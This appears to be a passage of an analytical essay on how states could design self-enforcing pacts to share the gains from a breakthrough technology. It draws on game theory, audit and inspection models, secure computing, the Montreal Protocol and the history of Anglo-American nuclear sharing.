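Suppose one state knows that its own chance of making the discovery is either 50 or 90 percent, while its rival knows only that the two are equally likely. Here one state knows more than the other, whereas the states in the earlier example were overconfident. The table shows the utility the informed state expects from staying out and from two possible pacts.

| | If its chance is 50% | If its chance is 90% |
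| --- | --- | --- |
| No pact | 5 | 9 |
| Winner pays 4 | 5.90 | 9.02 |
| Winner pays 50 | 7.07 | 7.07 |

If the rival offers only an equal split, the state accepts at even odds and refuses when it is far ahead, so its answer reveals its position. After a refusal, the rival would offer it a guaranteed 81 and keep 19, since the rival's 10 percent chance of winning is worth very little. But if refusing an equal split leads to an offer of 81, a state with even odds will refuse too.

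The rival could offer 81 from the start and get a utility of 4.36. It could insist on an equal split, which would give it 7.07 if the state accepts and 1 if it refuses, or 4.04 on average. It does better by offering the state a choice between the two pacts in the table. A state with even odds picks the large payment, a state that is far ahead picks the small one, and the rival's expected utility is 4.93. Insurers similarly sell a cheaper policy with a large deductible, which appeals to customers who don't expect to claim.

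Secrecy is more damaging when the possible positions are further apart. Suppose the state knows whether its chance of winning the income is 10 or 90 percent, while the rival knows only that the two are equally likely. The state will accept an equal split only if its chance is 10 percent, in which case the rival gives up half of an income it was 90 percent likely to win. A rival that understands this won't offer an equal split, even though the odds are even on average. Economists call this problem adverse selection, in which an offer attracts the partners that the other side least wants.

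Making both states reveal their progress before they negotiate is an obvious remedy, but it can leave both worse off. Hirshleifer's classic argument in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971) is that information can hurt everyone if it arrives before people have insured themselves, because nobody can insure against something already known. States lose in the same way when they wait for news before signing. If both put the leader's chance at 70 percent, and a reliable report will show it to be 50 or 90 percent with equal probability, waiting for the report before signing lowers the average surplus from 42 to 34.

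Openness can also weaken a pact already in force. *Relational Communication* (2019) finds that public information can damage a self-enforcing relationship, partly because the parties must then be willing to comply in each situation, not just on average. Suppose cooperation will be worth either 0.5 or 3.5 a year to the discoverer, with equal probability. If the discoverer doesn't know which, it will pay up to 32.8, the same as if the value were certain to be 2, the average. If it learns that the value is 0.5, it will pay no more than 8.8.

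If one state already knows its own position, offering it a choice of pacts will usually work better than demanding full disclosure, which it would probably evade.

### Getting a state to announce a discovery

A treaty could try to get states to reveal what they know through questionnaires, rewards, deadlines or several rounds of bargaining. A standard result called the revelation principle makes it easier to search among the many possible designs. For any set of rules, a treaty designer can work out how each state would act, given what it knows. The designer can then replace those rules with ones that ask each state what it knows and give it the result its best strategy would have produced. A state can't gain by lying, because a lie would only get it the result of a strategy it had already rejected. So a treaty that gives states no reason to lie can achieve anything a more complicated treaty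 can. The choice between a payment of 4 and a payment of 50 is a small example. The principle assumes, however, that the parties will carry out the rules, and a treaty may still have to give states something in return for honesty.

Curello and Sinander (2021), in *Screening for Breakthroughs*, use this principle to study how to get someone to report a discovery promptly. In their model, an agent privately sees a breakthrough at an unpredictable time and can prove it to a principal at any time afterwards. The breakthrough expands the benefits the two could share, but the agent would be worse off if the principal used it only for the principal's own benefit. The principal controls everything the agent receives, before and after disclosure, and can make binding promises about it.

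The paper's main example is unemployment insurance. A worker gets a job offer that the government can't see, and may prefer to keep collecting benefits. The government can make the job more attractive by lowering taxes, or make unemployment less attractive by cutting benefits.

Curello and Sinander prove that under the best schemes the agent is always indifferent between disclosing now, disclosing later and never disclosing. The reward for disclosure therefore equals what the agent would get by staying silent. A generous benefit in year ten makes silence more valuable in every earlier year and so raises the reward needed in all of them, while a generous benefit in year one doesn't affect later years. The best scheme is therefore most generous at the beginning. If withholding benefits costs the principal a constant amount per unit, the benefit stays high until a deadline and then drops sharply;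 otherwise it may decline gradually. In 2021 Germany paid unemployed workers 60 percent of their previous net salary until a deadline and €446 a month after it, while Italy cut its benefit by 3 percent a month from the fourth month. The deadline should be later when the breakthrough is likely to take longer.

Curello and Sinander assume that the agent can't use the breakthrough without the principal's knowledge. Under that assumption, a discoverer in the running example has no reason to hide the discovery, since it would rather keep 67.2 a year than leave the technology unused. It would hide the discovery only if it could earn more than 67.2 a year in secret. That would be hard with a new kind of power station, but perhaps not with a better method of designing drugs or breaking codes.

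Suppose that it could earn the full 100 in secret. With k at 2, hiding gives it a utility of 12 a year as long as the other state keeps cooperating, compared with 10.2 if it announces the discovery and pays 32.8. A deadline can still help. If the other state will stop cooperating at a fixed date unless a discovery has been announced, hiding will be worth only 10 a year from then on, and the discoverer will announce it by that date. To get an announcement n years earlier, the treaty must leave the discoverer with an average yearly utility of at least

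12 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) + 10.2 × 0.9ⁿ

For an announcement five years before the deadline, this comes to 10.94, so the payment can be at most about 20 a year. For an announcement ten years before, the limit is about 12 a year. As a side effect, the discount makes winning early more valuable, which gives both states more reason to race. Tian (2026), in *Endogenous Information Design and Informational Evolution in Dynamic Economic Systems*, shows more generally that disclosure rules and incentives usually can't be designed separately when disclosure changes the return on the work that produces the information.

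This scheme depends heavily on the other state keeping its promises. Once the discoverer announces its success five years early, the other state could threaten to stop cooperating unless the discoverer pays 32.8 instead of 20, and the discoverer would give in. If the discoverer expects this, it will stay silent until the deadline. The other state would also be tempted to extend the deadline, because ending cooperation would hurt both sides and a silent state may really have found nothing.

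The other state controls only k, whereas the principal in Curello and Sinander's model controls everything the discoverer receives. If the discovery reduces k to 0.2, the threat to withdraw cooperation can secure at most 3.6 a year, with or without a deadline. The other state then has to rely on its own intelligence services, or on an accident like those that expose secret research in Stafford and Trager's model.

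### Auditing the gains

A state that has announced its discovery could still understate what it earns. If the treaty gave the other state a third of reported earnings, the discoverer would report as little as it could.

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studies contracts in which only one party knows its income and an audit is expensive. Without an audit, the payment can't depend on income, because that party would always report whatever figure led to the smallest payment. So the contract sets a fixed payment, but lets a party that has done badly ask for an audit and pay less. The party will ask only if the reduced payment plus the audit fee is less than the fixed payment. If the fixed payment is 30 and an audit costs 2, for example, the payment after an audit must be below 28. Townsend proves, under some further assumptions, that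 the best contract of this kind calls for an audit only when income falls below a certain level. An ordinary bond works similarly, since the borrower pays a fixed amount unless it goes bankrupt and has to open its books.

In a sharing pact, the discoverer would pay a fixed sum every year and would have to prove any claim of hardship. The other state wouldn't need to know how much the technology earned in good years, but it would receive only the fixed sum even if the technology earned far more than expected.

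Townsend also shows that random audits can do better than certain ones, because the threat of an audit keeps people honest at lower cost. In general, hiding income doesn't pay if

chance of detection × penalty ≥ amount hidden

If a discoverer hides 10 and has a 20 percent chance of being caught, the penalty must be at least 50 to deter hiding. A severe enough penalty would make audits almost unnecessary, and in some versions of Townsend's model the chance of an audit can be close to zero. A court can impose such a penalty on a company, but a state will pay a fine only if paying is better than losing the other side's cooperation. The compliance constraint therefore limits the penalty as well as the payment.

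The running example shows how tight the limit is. Suppose the payment depends on reported income, and the discoverer can falsely report that the technology earned nothing. Let h be the utility it gains in a year by paying nothing instead of s, which is 10 − √(100 − s). If the other state detects the lie, which happens with probability q, it stops cooperating for good. The discoverer then loses k a year but also stops paying, so its net loss is k − h a year, starting next year. With δ at 0.9, that loss is worth 9(k − h) today. Honesty is the best policy if

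q × 9(k − h) ≥ h

A larger payment increases the discoverer's temptation to lie. It also reduces the penalty for lying, because a discoverer that pays a lot has less to lose when the pact ends.

| Chance of detecting a false report each year | Largest credible payment (k = 2) |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 32.8 |
| 50% | 30.0 |
| 20% | 24.1 |
| 10% | 18.0 |
| 5% | 12.0 |

Even a one in five chance of catching a lie supports almost three-quarters of the payment that perfect detection would, because the discoverer risks losing every future year of cooperation to save one year's payment. But these figures assume that the other state never makes a false accusation. If honest reports had a 5 percent chance of looking false each year, and the states permanently ended cooperation the first time one did, the pact would last 20 years on average. The states would need to respond more mildly to weak evidence,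 which would also deter lying less.

### What inspectors might learn

Inspections make lies easier to detect, but they can also expose things a state has good reason to protect. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this problem has prevented many agreements that would have left both sides better off. In their model, one state might arm in secret and another wants to check that it isn't. Inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use what it learns to attack or win an arms race. If inspections exposed nothing sensitive, some level of inspection would always support a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. But when inspections reveal too much, no level is both informative enough for one side and safe enough for the other.

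Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's starkest case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The office that had concealed the programmes was also responsible for Saddam Hussein's personal security, and his palaces were large enough to hide weapons work. Inspections that could have proved Iraq's compliance would therefore also have revealed how to overthrow him, and the CIA had already penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would have been avoided if inspections had not posed this risk to Hussein. That is hard to establish, since the United States was already trying to remove him, but there is strong evidence that he feared inspections would help his enemies do so.

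How easily a state can hide its progress also depends on the physical nature of the technology. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could easily count in the shipyards. They reached no agreement on aircraft, partly because civilian factories could quickly switch to military production. Checking aircraft and armies would have required inspections, which Britain resisted because they would have revealed how little war material it had. Most discoveries valuable enough to share would probably be more like aircraft than warships. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states want to limit military competition without giving up the civilian benefits.

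Auditors who understood the technology well enough to judge its profits might also learn how to copy it. Townsend's fixed payment reduces this risk as well as saving audit fees, because the discoverer has to admit auditors only when it claims to be doing badly. Inspections before the discovery are riskier because they could show a rival how to catch up or which buildings to bomb.

Carefully designed inspections can sometimes solve the problem. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it couldn't accept such inspections by the Soviets. The treaty the two countries concluded in 1987 relied on narrower checks. At one missile factory, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. The sensor couldn't rule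 out every violation, but both sides judged that the inspections as a whole revealed enough. A neutral inspector who reported only whether a state was complying could serve the same purpose, if both states trusted that inspector to be honest and to keep out spies.

Politics can also change what states will accept. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible. States that had expected the other side to cheat may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification.

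### Secure computing as a neutral inspector

A computer that neither side can tamper with might do some of an inspector's work. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to a related problem. An inventor has to show an invention to a buyer to prove its value, but the buyer could then use it without paying, so the inventor shows nothing and they make no deal.

The proposed solution uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that runs programs without letting the machine's owner see the data inside. The inventor and the buyer each send an AI agent into it. The inventor's agent reveals the invention, the buyer's agent assesses it, and they bargain over a price. The environment releases the invention and the payment together if both agents accept, and deletes everything if either refuses.

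The same arrangement could calculate what a discoverer owes from its accounts without revealing them to anyone. Before signing, the two states could enter their research results and receive only a proposed division of the gains. But a proposed division of 81 to 19, for example, would still reveal to both states which one is ahead.

Secure hardware can also be broken into if the secret is valuable enough. To make this harder, Stephenson and colleagues divide the secret among five providers, so that at least three must collude to steal it. They estimate that three colluding providers would have a 4.4 percent chance of being caught and that each would then lose $7.5 billion. With those figures, the system can protect a secret worth up to about $1 billion. As with audits, the chance of detection and the size of the penalty limit how valuable a secret the providers can be trusted with. For a secret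 worth $1 trillion, the chance of catching them would have to be about 98 percent. Stephenson and colleagues call their assumptions somewhat ad hoc, and several of them work for cryptocurrency companies, which would benefit from wider use of such systems. Their estimate also leaves out the possibility that a government orders providers in its territory to hand over the secret, which would be the obvious danger in a pact between states.

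Announcing a discovery can help rivals even if the details stay secret. Stephenson and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Merely confirming that it had achieved a controlled nuclear chain reaction would have helped rival programmes avoid dead ends. A discoverer that has to announce its success promptly gives its rivals the same kind of help.

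Secure computing also can't guarantee that the data it receives are true. A discoverer could enter false accounts or leave out a laboratory that nobody else knows about. Records that other parties also hold, such as those of foreign sales, shipments and bank transfers, would be harder to falsify. Secure computing therefore looks more useful for auditing the income from a known technology than for finding a secret one.

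## Do more signatories make the agreement stronger or weaker?

Most of the calculations so far involve two states, but dozens might want to sign a pact to share a discovery. Extra signatories could put more pressure on the discoverer to pay, or each could rely on the others to apply that pressure.

Barrett's 1994 article on environmental treaties defined "self-enforcing" in a way that suits large groups. Under this definition, a treaty is self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. A treaty can fail this test even if every signatory keeps its word.

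### A stable group of four

Barrett (1997), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, uses a simple linear model. Suppose that contributing to a shared good, such as a clean atmosphere, costs a country 1 and gives 0.3 to every country, including itself. A country that contributes alone loses 0.7. If n countries contribute, each of them gets

0.3n − 1

Each member's net gain is −0.1 in a group of three and 0.2 in a group of four, so four is the smallest group that gains by contributing. It is also stable. If one of the four left, the other three would lose by continuing to contribute, so they would stop, and the country that left would get nothing instead of 0.2. A fifth country has no reason to join, because it gets 1.2 as an outsider and would get only 0.5 as a member.

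In a world of 100 countries, then, only four contribute. Each of the four gets 0.2, and each outsider gets 1.2. Every country would get 29 under full cooperation, so the treaty achieves 4 percent of the possible gain.

A treaty among all 100 countries would fail because the members could not credibly threaten to stop cooperating if one left. The other 99 would still get 28.7 each by continuing, and the country that left would get 29.7.

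This problem remains even if countries are patient. Barrett also studies a repeated version of the game, in which a country that cheats has to contribute alone for a period, giving each of the others 0.3. In a group of four, the others prefer this to resuming cooperation, which would give them 0.2 each. In a group of five, resuming cooperation would give them 0.5 each, so they would rather forgive the cheat. Barrett proves that no other punishment can sustain full cooperation in a group larger than four if the members are free to renegotiate.

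Barrett concludes that treaties can sustain full cooperation among all countries only when the total gains are small. For example, if each contribution gave every country only 0.0101, all 100 countries would have to contribute before any of them had a net gain. All 100 would sign, since any departure would end the treaty, but each country's net gain would be only 0.01.

### Challenges to the pessimistic result

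Karp and Simon (2012) show in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* that this pessimism depends on assumptions about costs. Earlier models of pollution treaties assumed that the cost of each further cut in pollution rises at a steady or increasing rate. That assumption limits a stable treaty to three members if countries would make some cuts on their own and the benefits of cuts are linear.

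But a country that can switch between coal, gas and solar power may find that if replacing one coal plant is worthwhile, so is replacing many. Members of a treaty take account of the benefits to one another, so each new member gives the others a reason to cut emissions further. If one more member would lead them all to switch technology on a large scale, the newcomer gains a lot by joining. Karp and Simon prove that a stable treaty can then be any size, even if the potential gains are large. Their proof doesn't establish how often real costs follow this pattern.

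Chander and Tulkens (2006), in *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements*, question whether Barrett's idea of self-enforcement adds anything to efficiency and stability. They favour a test based on the core, from cooperative game theory, which an agreement passes if no group of countries could do better by breaking away. They assume that after a departure the remaining countries each act alone. In the linear example, a country that left the group of 100 would then get nothing instead of 29, so it would stay.

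The two approaches differ on what the other 99 countries would do. Barrett expects them to carry on because each would lose 28.7 by stopping. That seems more realistic for a treaty that governments can renegotiate at any time.

### When members can exclude outsiders

States can withhold a discovery, or the income from it, from a country that refuses to sign, which they cannot do with a clean atmosphere. If the members in the linear example could withhold all the benefits from outsiders, a country that left the group of 100 would lose 29 and gain nothing, so every country would want to stay.

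With 100 countries, full participation is stable even if outsiders receive up to about 97 percent of the benefits that members do. If outsiders receive a fraction λ of the benefits, a country stays in the group as long as 29 is at least 29.7λ. With only ten countries, the limit is about 74 percent, because each member's contribution is larger relative to its gains. No country would want to be one of only three members, but the treaty could avoid this by taking effect only when at least four have joined.

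A sharing pact rewards joining in this way because the discoverer has to pay only the states that signed. The discoverer can also lose more by reneging when there are more signatories. In the running example, suppose several states sign, the discoverer keeps an equal share of the 100, and all the other signatories stop cooperating if it fails to pay even one of them. The table shows how much their cooperation must be worth to the discoverer each year for the agreement to hold.

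| States in the pact | Income the discoverer keeps | Total cooperation value needed | Needed from each other state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 4.70 | 2.35 |
| 5 | 20 | 6.14 | 1.54 |
| 10 | 10 | 7.60 | 0.84 |

A larger group can hold the discoverer to an equal split even if no single member matters much to the discoverer. But this requires that each state's cooperation adds to the total value the discoverer gets from the group, and that states that are still being paid will act on behalf of one that isn't.

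### Buying off one signatory

Suppose state A has made the discovery, and B and C supply it with the same raw material. Supplies from both are worth 2 a year to A, and supplies from only one are worth 1.6, since either can provide most of what A needs. B and C have promised to cut A off together if it fails to pay even one of them. If A believes this, it will pay up to 32.8 in total, or 16.4 to each.

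A could instead offer B 20 a year to keep supplying it, and pay C nothing.

| A's choice | B receives | C receives | A's yearly utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay both | 16.4 | 16.4 | 10.20 |
| Pay neither and lose both suppliers | 0 | 0 | 10.00 |
| Buy off B and lose C | 20 | 0 | 10.54 |

B prefers 20 to 16.4, and it would get nothing if it sided with C and A refused to give in. B can also trust the offer, because A would pay up to 26.7 to keep its only remaining supplier. C's best response is to offer A the material for less than 20. B could then undercut C, and they could keep undercutting each other until A paid almost nothing.

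This tactic works much less well if B and C provide different things. If each one's cooperation is worth a separate 1 a year, A can offer B at most 17.2 a year to abandon C. B may do better by refusing. If A must make up for a missed payment before cooperation resumes, as in the two-state case, B could receive 30.8 in the first year and 16.4 a year after that, which is worth more to B than 17.2 every year.

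The signatories could also require the discoverer to pay into a common fund with fixed shares, so that it couldn't openly pay one of them more than another. But it could still offer favours outside the fund, such as cheap loans or weapons. A new signatory therefore strengthens the pact most if it provides something the discoverer can't get from the existing signatories. A signatory that provides the same things as others gives the discoverer one more state to play off against the rest.

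A group can fail to carry out a threat even if no one bribes its members. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) discusses a punishment under the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, that would suspend a violator's right to sell emission permits. Suspending a large seller would raise the price of permits, which would help other sellers but hurt buyers, so the buyers might oppose it. The paper contrasts this with the European Union's 2003 threat to impose tariffs after the United States broke trade rules by taxing imported steel. The EU could act without a coalition of countries with conflicting interests, and the United States dropped its tariffs before the EU carried out the threat.

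### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators, aerosols and electronics factories. *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2023) lists 198 parties, 147 of them developing countries with more time to comply. Under the treaty, countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

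A country benefits from the ozone layer whether or not it joins the Montreal Protocol, so the treaty relies on penalties and rewards that members can direct at particular countries. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) describes how these worked. From January 1990, members had to stop importing the main CFCs from countries outside the treaty, unless those countries could show they were following its rules. A ban on exports to outsiders followed in 1993. Members also agreed to stop importing outsiders' products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. They considered a ban on goods made with CFCs, such as electronics, but dropped it in 1993 because detecting tiny traces of the chemicals would have been too expensive.

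In 1990 the members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay developing countries' extra costs of complying. It started with $160 million for 1991 to 1993, plus $80 million to cover India and China. Contributions rose to $510 million for the next three years and a record $965 million for 2024 to 2026. The Fund had paid out $3.63 billion by 2021, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Polluting the Protocol* (2024). In November 2026 the parties met in Kigali to negotiate contributions for the next three years. Estimates of the need ranged from $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion.

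South Korea provides the best evidence that the trade restrictions mattered. Its production of ozone-depleting chemicals rose from 36 percent of its consumption in 1989 to 52 percent in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. It also expected the costs of switching to be much higher than any help from the Fund. But it joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992. It had exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the threatened ban on goods made with CFCs put its sales to the United States and Europe at risk.

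Money mattered more for India and China, which had nearly 40 percent of the world's population and made clear they would join only if they received enough financial help. The trade restrictions had been in the treaty since 1987, but very few developing countries apart from Mexico joined before the 1990 agreement on the Fund, so the threat of losing trade was evidently not enough for most of them. OECD argues that once the Fund had attracted the largest countries, the restrictions brought in most of the others, because each new member left outsiders with fewer countries to trade with. It also warns that nobody can precisely separate the effects of the Fund and the restrictions.

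There is less evidence that promises of technology made a difference by themselves. Developing countries wanted technology on "preferential and non-commercial terms", but rich countries promised only "fair and most favourable conditions". Most of the technology arrived through projects that the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund paid for. Manufacturers had also signalled that they would replace CFCs, so a country that stayed out of the Protocol risked being left with an obsolete industry.

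In a later study, Lundberg and colleagues find that countries with more regional trade agreements ratified amendments to the Montreal Protocol sooner, especially if those agreements contained clauses on ozone-depleting substances. This suggests that trade continued to influence governments after they had joined.

Barrett attributes the treaty's success largely to the trade restrictions. Members had good reason to enforce them, because the restrictions stopped production from moving to countries outside the treaty. But Barrett argues that the extra gains from cooperation were small, because the benefits of protecting the ozone layer were so large relative to the costs that every industrial country would have banned the chemicals by itself. The main task was to bring in poorer countries.

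The rich countries also had a lasting reason to pay, because a developing country that lost its funding could keep using CFCs. A state that loses the race for a discovery may have no similar threat to make. Trade restrictions would put pressure on a discoverer only if the discoverer needed the other members' markets as much as South Korea did.

### Treaties on breakthrough technologies

*Climate Treaties and "Breakthrough" Technologies* (Barrett, 2006) examines whether countries that can't agree to cut emissions could instead use a pair of treaties, one to fund research on a technology that makes cutting them cheap and another to adopt it. It concludes that this generally would not improve cooperation, because countries would still be tempted to let others pay for adoption. The exception is a technology that becomes more worthwhile as more countries use it. Once enough countries have adopted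 it, the others follow in their own interest.

Hoel and de Zeeuw (2010) are more hopeful in *Can a focus on breakthrough technologies improve the performance of international environmental agreements?*, because research can reduce the cost of adoption. In the linear example, suppose that research costing 100 in total would reduce each country's cost of contributing from 1 to 0.25. A country's own contribution would then bring it a benefit of 0.3, which is more than the cost, even if no others contributed. All 100 countries would therefore contribute, and each would gain 29.75 before paying for the research.

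Four countries could split the research bill and still gain 4.75 each. If one left, the other three would have to pay 33.3 each, which is more than they would gain, so the group of four is stable. As before, only four countries sign, but the total gain is 2,875 instead of 116.

This works because the countries that pay for the research want everyone else to use the results. For example, a state that invents a cheap clean fuel benefits when its rivals burn less coal. But a state that discovers a new weapon, or a product it could sell at a monopoly price, has a strong reason to keep the technology to itself.

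*Sharing R&D Investments in Breakthrough Technologies to Control Climate Change* (Rubio 2015) studies a case closer to a sharing pact, in which members pool their research and outsiders receive only part of the benefit. A treaty that includes every country can be stable even when the gains are large, if climate damage is severe enough to justify eliminating emissions and little of the technology leaks to outsiders. A country that leaves must spend more on research than it did as a member. But Rubio assumes that signing binds members to share what they find. If a successful member could keep its results, the others would have paid to join and be no better off than outsiders.

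## What happened when states promised to share nuclear technology?

The closest historical equivalent to a sharing pact is the August 1943 agreement by Britain and the United States to pool their atomic research, two years before either had a bomb. The agreement worked until the bomb was built, but by the end of 1946 the United States had almost stopped sharing, and Britain was pursuing atomic energy largely alone.

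### The promises of 1943 and 1944

Britain waited too long to bargain. In 1941, when its research was ahead, it responded coolly to President Roosevelt's suggestion of a joint project. By July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, had warned Churchill that this pioneering work was "a dwindling asset". The Americans then began to restrict what they shared. In February 1943 Churchill asked for cooperation to resume, in messages included in the U.S. State Department's *List of papers* for that year's conferences.

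The terms of the *Quebec Agreement* (1943) reflect how far the odds had moved. Each state promised never to use the bomb against the other, and not to use it against anyone else or tell anyone else about it without the other's consent. They would exchange scientific research fully, but information about large plants only through special arrangements and only as far as needed to finish the bomb quickly. Churchill gave up any British claim to postwar industrial or commercial gains beyond what the US President considered fair. In the running example, this is like letting the discoverer choose s after the discovery.

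Britain accepted these terms because its outside option was poor. It could not afford huge plants in wartime, and German bombers could have reached them. It therefore fulfilled its side of the bargain first, by sending its scientists to North America and postponing its own production programme.

In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill went further. The record of their conversation at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park provided for full collaboration "for military and commercial purposes" after Japan's defeat, unless both governments agreed to end it. Three days later Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, that he wanted a complete exchange with Britain after the war. Bush described these remarks as very general in a memorandum quoted in the U.S. State Department's *Editorial note*.

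Hardly anyone in Washington knew of the Hyde Park promise. After Roosevelt died in April 1945, the responsible American officials could not find an authenticated copy, and the Secretary of War had to ask the British for one. Churchill's reply, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, enclosed a photograph of the document that a trusted officer had flown out.

### How the United States stopped sharing

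In November 1945 President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada signed a short statement that they desired "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. Britain was planning reactors to make plutonium and expected American help in designing them. This account comes from a memorandum written in about 1953 by Gordon Arneson, the State Department's adviser on atomic energy (Arneson, in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*).

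American officials objected that the UN Charter required states to register their treaties, which would make an Anglo-American deal public and might spoil the UN's talks on international control. They also doubted that it was wise to help build plutonium reactors in Britain, because it was so exposed to attack. The Anglo-American talks broke down in April 1946.

Attlee, the British prime minister, then appealed to Truman. He argued that Britain had voluntarily given up work at home during the war and was now entitled to information that would help it catch up. He also complained that the Americans cooperated readily on raw materials, which benefited them, but much less on matters that benefited Britain. Truman replied that nobody had told him the statement covered the design of plants. He took "full and effective cooperation" to mean basic science only.

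Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act that August. According to the Arms Control Association, the Act made the entire nuclear programme secret and effectively banned the release of sensitive data on industrial uses as well as weapons.

This was a failure of the compliance constraint. Britain had already contributed its scientists and its head start, and the United States had the bomb. The United States still needed uranium, most of which came from the Belgian Congo. Under an interim deal of July 1946, the two countries split new ore equally. Britain soon had far more than it could use, while the American programme ran short.

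That shortage led the Americans to resume negotiations in late 1947. They wanted Britain's stockpile, a larger share of the Congo's output and British support in talks with South Africa. In January 1948 the two countries and Canada agreed on a *modus vivendi*, an informal working arrangement. It replaced the Quebec Agreement, which ended Britain's right to be consulted before the United States used the bomb. Under the new arrangement, the United States got most of the available ore and Britain got an exchange of information in nine areas, as far as each country's laws allowed.

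Arneson admits that the Americans were more restrictive in this exchange than Britain wanted. This was partly because Britain gave up a stockpile it could not take back, in return for a flow of information that the United States could slow whenever it chose.

Britain tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. In July 1958 Congress changed the law to let the United States share weapon designs with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" on its own, and the two countries signed the Mutual Defence Agreement the next day. They have exchanged designs and materials under it ever since.

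By then the United States had less to lose and more to gain from sharing. The Soviet Union also had hydrogen bombs, so keeping the secrets from Britain protected very little, and Britain had ideas of its own to trade. The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 had also made the United States keener to pool scientific work with its allies. Britain finally received the technology after it had shown that it could manage without it, so its case offers little reassurance to a state that gives up its own programme in return for a promise.

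### Why did the promise fail?

Roosevelt kept the agreements from Congress. This secrecy is a common explanation for the break, and it probably made the break more complete. Churchill later told Parliament that Senator Brien McMahon, who sponsored the 1946 Act, had said there would have been no such Act if the senators had seen the Quebec Agreement. But the talks had collapsed four months before Congress passed the Act, and the officials who refused British requests knew about the agreement. When leading senators learned of it in 1947, they were mainly angry that Britain had a say over the use of American bombs.

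Spy scandals also hardened attitudes. In March 1946 British police arrested Alan Nunn May, a physicist who had passed secrets to the Soviet Union while working in Canada, and the case strengthened support for a strict law. Yet Arneson's account of the American objections does not mention spies, though a diplomatic briefing might have left them out. The more damaging case, against Klaus Fuchs, became public in 1950. It helped end talks on a closer partnership but came too late to explain the original break.

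The wording was vague in places. Truman's narrow reading has some basis in the Quebec Agreement, which treated plants differently from research, but it is hard to reconcile with the Hyde Park record. Clearer language would have embarrassed Truman more, but Britain would still have had nowhere to sue, because the UN Charter bars states from invoking unregistered treaties before UN organs, including the International Court of Justice.

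Leverage fits the sequence of events best. The United States cooperated on uranium throughout, reopened talks when it ran short, and shared weapon designs once Britain had its own. Britain controlled half of the new ore in 1946 and still got nothing for it, but it needed the United States far more than the United States needed Britain. Congress approved a loan of $3.75 billion to Britain in July 1946 and was considering Marshall Plan aid when the two governments made the 1948 deal. A threat to withhold ore is not credible from a government that cannot withstand the response, so k was smaller than one would estimate from the uranium alone.

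### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, while refusing to help Britain with reactors, the United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities. No state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working.

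Under that order of steps, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and abandon its own programme while the United States still had bombs. When it came time to give up those bombs, the United States could have chosen to keep its monopoly, and the Soviet Union would have had no programme to restart quickly. Even if the United States gave them up, its scientists would still have known how to make more. Inspectors would also have seen where Soviet industry was and how weak the country was after the war.

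The Soviet counter-proposal reversed the order. As the Arms Control Association recounts, it required the United States to eliminate every bomb before a less intrusive control body was created, and Washington refused. Once the United States had disarmed, the Soviet Union could have continued its own programme in secret. Under each proposal, the other side had to give up its protection first and trust a promise afterwards. Small, simultaneous steps might have reduced the risk, but it is difficult to judge how much of a hidden research programme equals a few bombs. The order of steps may not have been decisive anyway, because Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and it is doubtful that any American offer would have stopped it.

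### How civilian technology got into the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 shares civilian nuclear technology, which is much less valuable than the bomb. It lets five states (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep nuclear weapons, and all its other members promise never to acquire any. In return, those other members expected help with technology such as power reactors and medical isotopes.

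The original draft of the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not include a promise to share nuclear technology. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the transfer of weapons technology. Stafford and Trager recount in a case study of the treaty that the other states objected to a permanent division between nuclear haves and have-nots. Some of these states had bargaining power because American intelligence had judged in 1958 that they could build a bomb within a decade. Washington and Moscow began revising the text in the second half of 1967. The UN General Assembly approved it in June 1968, after the drafters had added two articles on sharing the benefits of nuclear energy.

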